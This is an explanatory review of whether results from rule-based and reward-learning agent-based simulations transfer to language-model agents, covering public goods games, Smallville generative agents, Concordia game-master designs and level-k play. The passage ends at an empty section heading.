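# Do results from rule-based simulated agents transfer to language model agents?

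## What would it mean for a simulation result to transfer to language model agents?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents interact to produce collective outcomes. Social scientists have used such models for decades to study how neighbourhoods segregate, how prices settle, how new products spread, and whether people who gain by cheating one another can still cooperate. The agents usually follow a few simple rules written in code. Since about 2023, researchers have also built agents from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent can replace a rule-based agent in a simulation, and it can also negotiate or trade for a real client, so it matters which older findings still hold when an LLM makes the choices. A result transfers if it was true of one kind of agent and is also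 true of another kind in the same environment.

### The older agents

*Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2006) describes the standard experiment as putting a varied population into an environment, letting the agents interact by simple local rules, and checking whether the social pattern of interest appears. The pioneering example it gives is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, which Schelling first ran without a computer.

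A rule-based agent can be small enough to print in full. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, use the Bass model of how an innovation spreads. In each step, which often stands for a year, every agent who has not yet adopted the product draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and follows one rule:

IF x₁ < p, or x₂ < q × (neighbours who have adopted ÷ all neighbours), THEN adopt.

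Here p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of neighbours, and the agent has no other traits. Suppose p = 0.01, q = 0.15, and four of an agent's ten neighbours have adopted. Advertising gives the agent a 1% chance of adopting this year and the neighbours add 6%, for a total of about 7%. Raising p brings early adoption forward, while raising q steepens the later part of the adoption curve.

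In an evolutionary model, individual strategies can be just as crude, but the mix of strategies in the population changes because agents copy the ones that earn more. If free-riders earn more than contributors, contributors become rarer over the generations without any agent needing to understand why.

A reward-learning agent changes its own behaviour by trial and error. The usual method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in situation s. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

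Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much it weighs future rewards. The agent learns from numbers alone, so it could learn to set prices without any representation of what a price is.

### One decision by an LLM agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's input and processes its output. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) published the full prompts for *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, so we can follow a single decision from start to finish.

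The harness first sends the model a prompt saying that it is, say, Player 2 of four, that its "sole objective" is to maximise its own score, and that it has 20 tokens and may put any number of them into a common pot. The prompt also lists what everyone contributed in earlier rounds, and ends by asking for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 0 to 20, in a fixed format. The model writes a reply. In one first round, Mixtral wrote that there was no past behaviour to go on and that giving half would encourage the others. The harness uses only the number from the reply to work out the payoffs, then adds the round to the history and writes a new prompt for the next round. The model retains nothing between calls, so its only record of earlier rounds is the history in the prompt.

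The four models in that study were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all far behind the best models of late 2026, but the loop has not changed much.

Small choices in the harness can affect the results, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied the temperature in a similar ten-round game with Qwen 2.5 models. Higher temperatures went with slightly larger contributions in the first round and slightly smaller ones in the second half of the game.

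Studies also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the LLM. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) puts a single LLM agent into Schelling's segregation model and lets it judge only which neighbours are similar to it; the original rule then determines whether the agent is happy. The old result could therefore fail only if the LLM misclassified neighbours. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues point out that if the prompt tells the agent to adopt once enough friends have adopted, the simulation becomes rule-based again, and its agreement with the older model is not a discovery. Generative agent-based models, such as those built with the Concordia library, leave much more of the decision to the LLM.

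### Two games

Much of the older work concerns social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

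A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Defecting is the best response to both a cooperator (earning 5 instead of 3) and a defector (1 instead of 0). Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action earns more whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would.

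The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave four people 20 tokens each per round. Every token that anyone contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, contributor included. If player i contributes cᵢ, the payoff is

(20 − cᵢ) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

| Players giving all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
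|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6, a gain of 0.6. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, and in the Nash equilibrium everyone free-rides and keeps their 20 tokens. Playing ten rounds doesn't change this if the players are purely selfish and rational and know when the game ends. Nobody contributes in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. Contributing in round nine then can't affect round ten, so nobody contributes in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people take a while to get close to this outcome. By the final round of Fehr and Gächter's sessions, between 53 and 75% of participants contributed nothing.

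### Four levels of transfer

Modellers faced a version of the transfer question long before LLMs. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce one simulation of cultural change inside another, larger one. They distinguished numerical identity, distributional equivalence (the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable) and relational equivalence (the results show the same internal pattern, such as one quantity falling as another rises). The distinction mattered in their own attempt. Both programs produced fewer cultural regions on the largest grid than on the middle one, the surprising pattern they cared about, but the average on the largest grid was 16.25 regions in one program and 9.23 in the other. The apparent cause was a difference in the order in which agents took their turns, which the team had judged too small to bother with,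 and the gap closed once they removed it.

If turn order can make that much difference between two sets of rule-based agents, replacing the rule with a language model could make a much larger one. Results can agree at four levels: the direction of an effect, the threshold where behaviour changes, the size of the effect, and the process that produces it. For example, a study could test whether punishment raises contributions by adding a second stage to the public goods game, in which players see what everyone gave and may pay to reduce one another's earnings.

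Testing for direction means checking only whether contributions go up when agents can punish each other. The test still has to specify which older result it covers, because different kinds of simulated agents produce different results. Selfish calculating agents never punish, since punishing uses up their tokens and gains them nothing by the last round, so the option to punish doesn't change contributions. Agents given a rule such as "spend tokens to punish anyone below the average" may well push contributions up. People behave more like the second group. With punishment available, Fehr and Gächter's subjects sustained average contributions of 50 to 95% of their tokens, and in groups that stayed together 82.5% of players gave everything in the final round. If LLM agents gave more when punishment was available, their results would match those of people and the rule-based punishers, but not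 those of the selfish agents.

The threshold is the point at which punishment becomes strong enough to change what agents do, and for payoff-maximising agents it can be calculated. A player who gives nothing instead of 20 gains 12 tokens. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target, so four tokens of punishment cancel the gain and a fifth makes giving nothing worse than giving 20. Payoff-maximising agents who expect that much punishment, and who choose between giving everything and giving nothing, should switch at that point. LLM agents might switch at the same point, start contributing as soon as the prompt mentions punishment, or carry on as before however strong the punishment is.

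Two results can agree in direction but differ greatly in size. Suppose a punishment system raises contributions from 2 tokens to 16 in a rule-based model, but only from 15 to 16 among LLM agents. A designer who paid for the system because of the first result would gain very little with LLM agents. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests LLM agents on experiments first run with people, scores agreement on size separately because an agent can reach the right conclusion and still exaggerate the effect.

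Process is the hardest level to establish. Epstein notes that different rules can generate the same large-scale pattern, and gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern starting from the tip, which no plant would do. Contributions might rise because agents work out the expected fine, because they copy generous neighbours, or because the word "punish" leads them to imitate text in which people behave well. Fehr and Gächter avoided such wording with their human subjects, whose instructions referred to a "project" and to assigning "points", but Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt uses the word "punish". The process matters most when conditions change. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that a simulation may fail under conditions nobody has observed if its agents behave plausibly but through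 the wrong mechanism. For example, if the fine fell to zero, an agent that calculates fines should contribute less, while one that reacts to the word "punish" probably wouldn't.

### Stand-ins and deployed agents

Whether a result has transferred also depends on what the LLM agents are for. Some researchers use them as stand-ins for people, to try out a policy or an experiment cheaply. Others care about the agents themselves, because a firm or a household may let them bargain, buy or allocate on its behalf. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* that a claim about people needs evidence that the agents match people, but that a mismatch is also a finding when the AI's behaviour is itself the subject.

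In Teo's public goods runs, contributions from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters stayed flat or rose, whereas human contributions decay over ten rounds. This makes the models unsuitable for forecasting how a human group would behave. The result is still useful, and possibly encouraging, to someone about to deploy them in a shared project.

In matching markets, a result can transfer for one use of LLM agents but not the other. Under some procedures for assigning students to schools, theory shows that students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, yet people in laboratory experiments often misreport anyway. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that LLM agents reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects in comparable settings. The theory therefore predicts the behavior of LLM delegates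 better than that of people, but an LLM simulation would overstate how honestly real families report their preferences.

Stand-ins for people have to reproduce the spread of human behaviour as well as its average, and LLMs have a poor record of doing so. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) cites several studies in which LLMs capture only a narrow band around the most common human response. Better models may not fix this, since *HumanStudy-Bench* found that larger models did not reliably match people more closely.

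### Why the older results could mislead either way

*SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes any social simulation as B = f(P, E), where behaviour B is a function f of the population P and the environment E. The function can be a coded rule, a policy learned from rewards or an LLM. On this view, a transfer test changes f while keeping P and E fixed. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) does roughly this by running rule-based and LLM agents through the same game with the same starting resources.

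The difficulty is keeping E fixed. A rule-based agent responds only to what its modeller encoded, so renaming the game, reordering the options or adding a sentence of encouragement doesn't change its behaviour. An LLM agent receives the environment as prose, and anything in that prose can affect its answer. Liu and colleagues list studies in which simulated behaviour shifted with the assigned persona, the phrasing, the order of the options and the format of the reply.

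The prompts in two public goods studies give a language model rather different advice. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt tells the player to maximise its personal score. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tells the player that "the group earns more when contributions are high" and asks it to consider how this round's choice shapes later ones. A payoff-maximising rule doesn't use this advice. For such a rule, the games differ mainly in how much a contributed token returns to its owner, which is 0.4 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and it should contribute nothing in either.

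An older result can therefore fail because of something its modeller left out. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a stag hunt, in which four players earn 10 points each if they all hunt the stag. Anyone who hunts a hare earns 3 points whatever the others do, and the stag hunters then earn nothing. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each player could first broadcast a single non-binding word. The word didn't change the payoffs, and an agent without a rule for words would have ignored it.

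Transfer can also fail because the LLM agent ignores something the rule depends on. The argument that cooperation unravels from the last round depends on players noticing the last round. Teo's Qwen models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, so they did respond to the prompt's description of the horizon, but they did not cut their contributions even when the prompt marked the final round. This probably varies by model, since Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso in which the models did defect at the end.

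Agreement between rule-based agents and LLM agents can also mislead. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are among the most written-about situations in social science, and language models are trained on that literature. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that an agent may be matching patterns from its training text instead of reasoning about the game in front of it. A researcher would learn more from a game with the same payoffs and an unfamiliar story than from seeing an LLM agent reproduce the textbook result in the textbook game.

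## How are generative-agent and Concordia simulations built, and what have they shown?

Generative agent-based models use the language model for much more of the simulation than a public goods game does, where the player receives a page of rules and returns a number. Their agents have biographies and memories and describe in sentences what they want to do. In some of these models, another LLM decides what happens next. Much of this work builds on two designs from 2023: "generative agents", from a team at Stanford and Google, and Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind.

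### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each character starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, is described as a man who runs a pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The harness splits the paragraph into statements and stores them as the agent's first memories.

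From then on it adds everything the agent perceives and does to a *memory stream*, a time-stamped list in plain English. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so before each decision the harness scores every memory and passes on only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory. The LLM rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms. It gave tidying a room a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The harness rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, then adds them.

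Suppose a generative agent playing a student is discussing a chemistry test. Its memory of this morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. A chemistry lecture from two days ago might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.6, so the lecture goes into the prompt first. A rule-based agent uses the same variables at every step, but a generative agent fined for free-riding last week would take the fine into account only if that memory scored high enough to enter the prompt.

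*Reflection* turns memories into general conclusions. It runs whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness shows the LLM the latest 100 memories and asks for three questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves memories for each question, asks the LLM what can be concluded from them, and stores the conclusions in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. Without reflection, an agent named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the dormitory neighbour he kept passing in the corridor, but with reflection he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

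*Planning* keeps an agent's actions consistent over the day. The LLM drafts a plan for the day in five to eight blocks, then divides it into hour-long blocks and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model sent the agent Klaus to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. At each time step, the harness also prompts the LLM with what the agent perceives to determine whether the agent should react. If so, the LLM rewrites the rest of the plan.

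The design has outlasted gpt-3.5-turbo: the 2026 course text *Agentic Large Language Models* still teaches it.

### What the Smallville evaluation measured

Park and colleagues set out to make believable agents and measured how believable they were. After two game days, they asked the agents questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" They then asked 100 people to rank the believability of answers from five sources: the full agent, three versions with components removed, and crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the agent's life and answered in character. The team converted the rankings into ratings similar to those used in chess.

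| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Each component therefore helped, at least in interviews. The team removed components only at the interview stage and did not simulate the two days in the town separately for each reduced agent, so the ratings don't show how a whole town would have developed without reflection or planning. Park and colleagues describe the crowdworkers as a basic standard of competence, not the best that people could do.

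The team then looked at the town as a whole. At the start, only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez knew about her Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others, five went to it. Three of the other seven cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

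Nobody had programmed the news to spread, whereas a Bass model has an explicit rule for it. News spreads in both models, so they agree only on direction. To compare them further, a researcher would have to vary something, such as how many neighbours each agent meets, and check whether the two spreading curves change in the same way.

The evaluation also did not vary what an agent stood to gain. It did not charge for the party or raise a wage to see which agents would change their plans, so Smallville offers no evidence on whether its agents respond to incentives. High believability is not evidence of this either, because a character who gives generously to a common pot is as believable as one who gives nothing. A viewer who sees only one version of the game cannot tell whether the payoffs affected the character's choice.

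Park and colleagues observed that their agents were too agreeable. Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely refused, even though the ideas didn't fit her character. Over time her stated interests drifted towards theirs. The team suspects the cause is instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. If they are right, a social dilemma simulation built on such a model may show a lot of cooperation before the modeller introduces any institution to encourage it.

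### Concordia: components and a game master

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, kept the memory system of Smallville and made the rest of the agent modular. A Concordia agent consists of components that each supply a short text about one aspect of the agent, such as its identity, plan or finances. An LLM writes some of these texts from the agent's memories, and ordinary code can write others. For example, a hunger component could count the calories an agent has eaten.

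The environment is also partly a language model. Concordia borrows the idea of a *game master* from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player narrates the world and decides what the others' actions lead to. Let p(· | text) stand for the range of continuations an LLM might produce for a text, and let ~ mean "drawn at random from". One step of the simulation then looks like this:

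1. Each component updates its text: z ~ p(· | current components, memories).
2. The agent describes an action: a ~ p(· | updated components).
3. The game master decides what happened: e ~ p(· | state of the world, a).
4. The game master tells each agent what it observes: o ~ p(· | updated state of the world).

Alice might announce that she is going shopping, and the game master might answer that she went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle. The experimenter also lists "grounded variables", such as money or votes, that must stay consistent. The game master updates them after each event and is supposed to reject impossible actions, such as spending money that Alice doesn't have.

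### Acting appropriately instead of maximising a payoff

Vezhnevets and colleagues base their account of decisions on work by James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as if they were answering three questions:

- What kind of situation is this?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

A Concordia agent's components can ask the LLM these questions one after another, and the answers shape the agent's action. March and Olsen contrast this "logic of appropriateness" with a "logic of consequence", in which an agent compares the outcomes of its options. A payoff-maximising rule follows the logic of consequence, and so does a Q-learning program once it has learned the values of its actions.

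The two logics predict different responses to the same change. In the public goods game with a return of 0.4 per token, a payoff-maximising player gives nothing. If the return rose to 1.1, each token given would earn a profit, so the player would give all 20. A Concordia agent might answer that this is a neighbourhood project, that she is a retired teacher who cares about her street, and that such a person contributes. Those answers need not change when the return rises, but they could easily change if the experimenter renamed the project an investment club.

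Agents built this way could still follow the payoffs, because an LLM can calculate them while it works out what such a person would do. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that agents may look rational if the prompt asks them to play economists, though "there is no utility function under the hood". *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) suggests a simple "RationalActor" component for large economic forecasts. Two Concordia populations running on the same LLM could therefore respond quite differently to a tax if their designers chose different components.

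Concordia doesn't require the modeller to specify payoffs. Vezhnevets and colleagues see this as an advantage when nobody knows how individual choices combine into rewards, as with gossip or fashion. But it is a drawback for a transfer test, because without payoffs there is no best response or Nash equilibrium to compare the agents with.

### The 2024 Concordia contest

The largest public test of Concordia agents was a contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in autumn 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 participants made 878 submission attempts and that 25 teams entered a final agent. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma-2-9b, so the contest compared the code that teams wrote around it. Gemma-2-9b is a small Google model, far behind those of late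 2026.

The agents faced variations of five scenarios:

| Scenario | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken |
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, while some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike, which raises everyone's wages if enough join but costs each striker pay |
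| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders and win the villagers' support |

The organisers ran the scenarios in two modes. In *resident* mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and met a few outsiders designed by the organisers, such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. In *visitor* mode, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others. The idea comes from evolutionary models, in which researchers test whether a population that follows one strategy can resist a few newcomers that follow another.

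The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with new times, places and partners. An LLM converted each outcome into a score, which the organisers rescaled from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The average was 0.426. Agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario but did rather badly in most. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five of the submitted agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline.

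The ranking changed when the organisers had the five best submissions and the baseline play one another. An agent called MegaMind, which chose a personality to counter each opponent, had finished first in the earlier phase with an Elo rating of 1588. (Elo ratings, used in chess, rise when a player beats others.) Among these stronger partners it came last with 1433, below the baseline's 1459, although other ranking methods placed it fourth. The winner had come fourth in the earlier phase. It looked for common ground between the other players while tracking its own expected profit.

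Several teams also said that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which were new to the agents. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been tuned too closely to the practice scenarios, in which case the low scores wouldn't show the limit of what LLM agents can do. The teams also complained that agents' actions didn't match what they had said in conversation. A stronger model might well reduce both problems.

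The contest provides less evidence about transfer from older models. The organisers chose situations in which an agent benefits from finding opportunities for mutual gain, so a high score doesn't show what the agent would do when it could gain more by free-riding. The name "rational agent" is also misleading here, because that agent ran on Gemma like the others, and beating it is different from beating a program that calculates best responses. The change in the top rankings does fit a general lesson of evolutionary models, that a strategy's success depends on which other strategies are present.

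### One house-building economy, two kinds of agent

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) comes closer to a transfer test by building a similar economy twice, once with reward-learning agents and once in Concordia. The first version extends the AI Economist, a 2022 simulation in which agents on a grid gather materials, trade them and build houses. A central planner, which also learns from rewards, sets their taxes.

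Dizaji's economy has six agents and three materials: wood, stone and iron. Each type of house needs two of the materials. Three agents are experts who can build from the start. The other three are novices, who can buy finished houses from the experts or buy building skill until they are good enough to build. Dizaji wanted to know which form of government would encourage agents to build houses instead of trading houses or skill.

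The planner sets the taxes under every government. The difference is in who decides how to spend the revenue on replenishing the three materials:

- In the Full-Libertarian system, each agent directs its own taxes.
- In the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system, the agents vote and the planner carries out the result.
- In the Full-Utilitarian system, the planner decides alone.

In Concordia, the game master takes the planner's role. Dizaji instructed it to prioritize equality in some runs and productivity in others.

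| Version | Stated aim | System that favoured building |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Two mixed aims, results pooled | Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian |
| Concordia | Equality | Full-Utilitarian, slightly |
| Concordia | Productivity | Full-Libertarian |

The voting system therefore came first with reward-learning agents but never with LLM agents. In Concordia, the top-ranked system moved from one end of the range to the other when the game master's aim changed. In the AI Economist, Dizaji also compared counting every agent's vote with counting only the votes of a random half or the richest half. Building did best relative to trading when every agent's vote counted. The Concordia version has no equivalent experiment.

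The two worlds differ in too many ways to conclude that the result failed to transfer. The AI Economist result is the ratio of houses built to houses or units of skill traded, while the Concordia result compares the amounts built and traded. In Concordia's productivity runs, building and both kinds of trading were all highest under the Full-Libertarian system, so another system might have done better on the ratio.

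The planners' aims also differ. In the AI Economist, the planner maximised equality multiplied by productivity in one run and a welfare measure weighted towards poorer agents in the other. Both differ from telling a game master to pursue equality alone. The reward-learning agents learned their behaviour in this economy from scratch, whereas the LLM agents started with whatever their model had learned from text about houses, taxes and trade.

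Dizaji ran each setting once, so chance could explain some of the differences, especially the slight one in the equality runs. Dizaji acknowledges this and adds that the reward-learning agents may not have trained long enough to settle on their best behaviour. Dizaji also reports one hallucination in the Concordia runs, calls the worlds only "somewhat similar" and says the findings need further evaluation. The study shows that a researcher can build both versions, but not whether the same government would do best in both if the worlds matched.

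*LLM Economist* compares LLM agents with economic theory, which provides a fixed benchmark that Dizaji's comparison lacked. Up to 100 LLM agents respond to a tax planner, which settles close to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader chooses the best policy it can, knowing that everyone else will respond in their own interest. The resulting taxes produced higher overall welfare than a standard method from tax economics, and letting the agents vote periodically improved welfare further.

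### When a language model runs the world

In Dizaji's Concordia runs, the game master both set the taxes and decided the outcomes of the agents' actions. An instruction to care about equality could have led it to tax the experts more heavily, which is the kind of policy effect the study was looking for. The instruction could also have made it more likely to let a novice's attempt to build a house succeed. Either could change the number of houses, so the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two effects. In the AI Economist, the planner can affect the agents only through taxes and spending, because fixed code handles everything else.

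The same problem arises whenever an LLM runs the environment, because a transfer test has to hold the environment fixed. *ID-RAG* (2025) describes the game master as the environment's "state transition function", the part that takes the current state and the agents' actions and produces the next state. In a coded game, anyone can read that function, and a rule that a strike succeeds once four workers join applies in every run. An LLM game master might let a strike by three workers succeed because one of them made a moving speech, then let a strike by four fail in the next run.

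A researcher who doesn't know the real payoffs cannot work out the best response or the point at which a fine should start to deter. If LLM workers keep striking when, according to the model, they should give up, they may be ignoring their incentives or responding to a game master that rewards determination.

Agreement with an older result is also weaker evidence than usual, because a game master and its agents may run on the same LLM. If that model was trained on many stories in which solidarity wins, it can make the agents act in solidarity and, as game master, decide that they succeed. Vezhnevets and colleagues themselves rank consistency with earlier theory well below tests against new data on people.

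The description of the simulated world can also suggest the outcome. *Designing Reliable Experiments with Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (García Navarro, Koneva and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates Concordia with five agents, run on a Mistral model, who use an invented social network. One agent spreads false stories, and the background text says that "misinformation can spread easily" on this network. If false stories did spread in such a simulation, that text would be one obvious reason.

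Concordia studies from 2025 and 2026 use several methods to limit the game master's influence. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) simulates government institutions under communist, socialist and federal templates to test for corruption. Its game master only reacts and introduces no corrupt events of its own, and its prompt contains no preferred outcome. Any governance charter goes into the agents' memories, which avoids the ambiguity in Dizaji's design. A separate LLM then judges the transcripts, so the measurement still depends on a language model.

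*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reconstructs psychology experiments with Gemma 2, dividing each into scenes with a fixed place, cast and set of events. The agents can write anything, but the game master must follow the procedure. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) instead limits the agents to a list of actions, though a component of the simulation still determines whom each action affects and how.

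For a transfer test, it is safest to keep the payoffs in code. Concordia allows this because its components can contain ordinary equations. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* recommends coding the mechanics that matter to the research question and leaving the remaining details to the game master. In a public goods game, code would calculate everyone's earnings and the game master would only announce them. The experimenter could also send the game master the same list of actions 50 times and check that the earnings don't change.

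This gives up some of the freedom that attracts people to Concordia. United Nations University's *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals* presents a web tool that lets policymakers and teachers simulate labour strikes, peace talks and shared resources without writing code. A policymaker who uses it to compare two bargaining strategies would need to know whether the more successful one persuaded the simulated workers or only the game master.

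## How does a language model's play differ from a rational agent's?

Keeping the payoffs in code settles what each choice earns, but a modeller still has to assume how the agents respond to those earnings. Many predictions about incentives assume a rational agent, which:

- keeps the same aims throughout
- attends only to payoffs
- calculates correctly
- updates its beliefs about the other players as it sees what they do
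- reasons back from the last round
- makes the same choice however the game is worded.

People break all of these assumptions to some degree, so a language model that doesn't play like a rational agent may or may not play like a person.

### Aims and payoffs

A rational agent can be unselfish. Someone who always gives away half because they care about fairness is pursuing a stable aim, although predictions that assume selfishness will be wrong about them.

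In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A rational responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. People often refuse low offers, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models do the same unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers.

Instruction tuning may explain some of this. When Teo compared Qwen 2.5 models with and without it, the tuned models contributed more in the first round of the public goods game, and no other setting had as large an effect. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because untuned models continue text instead of following requests, so Teo gave them a different prompt that ended just before the contribution amount.

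Unstable aims make a model's play harder to predict than generous aims do. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. They used some of the descriptions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. They then tested the formula on a new description and compared it with a formula fitted to that description. A discrepancy of 0 means the first formula predicts just as well as the second, and 1 is the worst possible result.

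| Game | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest (explained below) | about 0.2 |
| Two-player games shown as a payoff table | about 0.2 |
| Public goods | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 |
| Dictator (one player decides how much to give another) | 0.525 |
| Trust (one player sends money, the other decides how much to return) | 0.525 |

The averages cover GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models, all small or old by late 2026. Their choices between lotteries followed much the same rule under every description. In the games involving fairness or trust, a model's generosity under one description poorly predicted its generosity under another. This is a problem for the study of social dilemmas, because a modeller can write a rule for an agent that always gives a third, but not for one whose generosity depends on how the game is described.

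### Calculation and the beauty contest

The two-thirds beauty contest tests how many steps ahead a player reasons. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and guessing higher makes no sense. If everyone guesses 66.7 or less, the target can't exceed 44.4, and another step of the same reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6. Repeating the argument indefinitely leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

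Real players stop much earlier. *Level-k* theory describes them by the number of steps they take. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. In the general form given in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a level-k player facing this game guesses

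50 × (2/3)ᵏ

so level 3 guesses 14.8 and the guesses approach 0 as k grows. In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment the average guess was about 37, slightly above level 1.

Guessing 0 is therefore a poor strategy against people. If the others average 37, the target is about 25. A player who guesses 0 has followed the logic to its end but is wrong about how the others will play.

Teo gave the game to Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At three of the five temperatures, the 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion models followed the expected order, with larger models guessing lower. The other two sizes did not fit this pattern. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9, almost the Nash equilibrium, but only when Teo heavily compressed its parameters to four bits. It guessed 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen, so its apparently perfect reasoning was a side effect of compression.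 The 32-billion model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, so it may have started at 100, the top of the range, and taken two-thirds twice.

Teo concludes that a model's size determines the level at which it plays. The beauty contest is weak evidence for this, since four models would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The result for the 3-billion-parameter model also shows a risk in transfer tests, because a researcher who ran only the compressed version could have reported that the model plays the equilibrium.

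### Learning from earlier rounds

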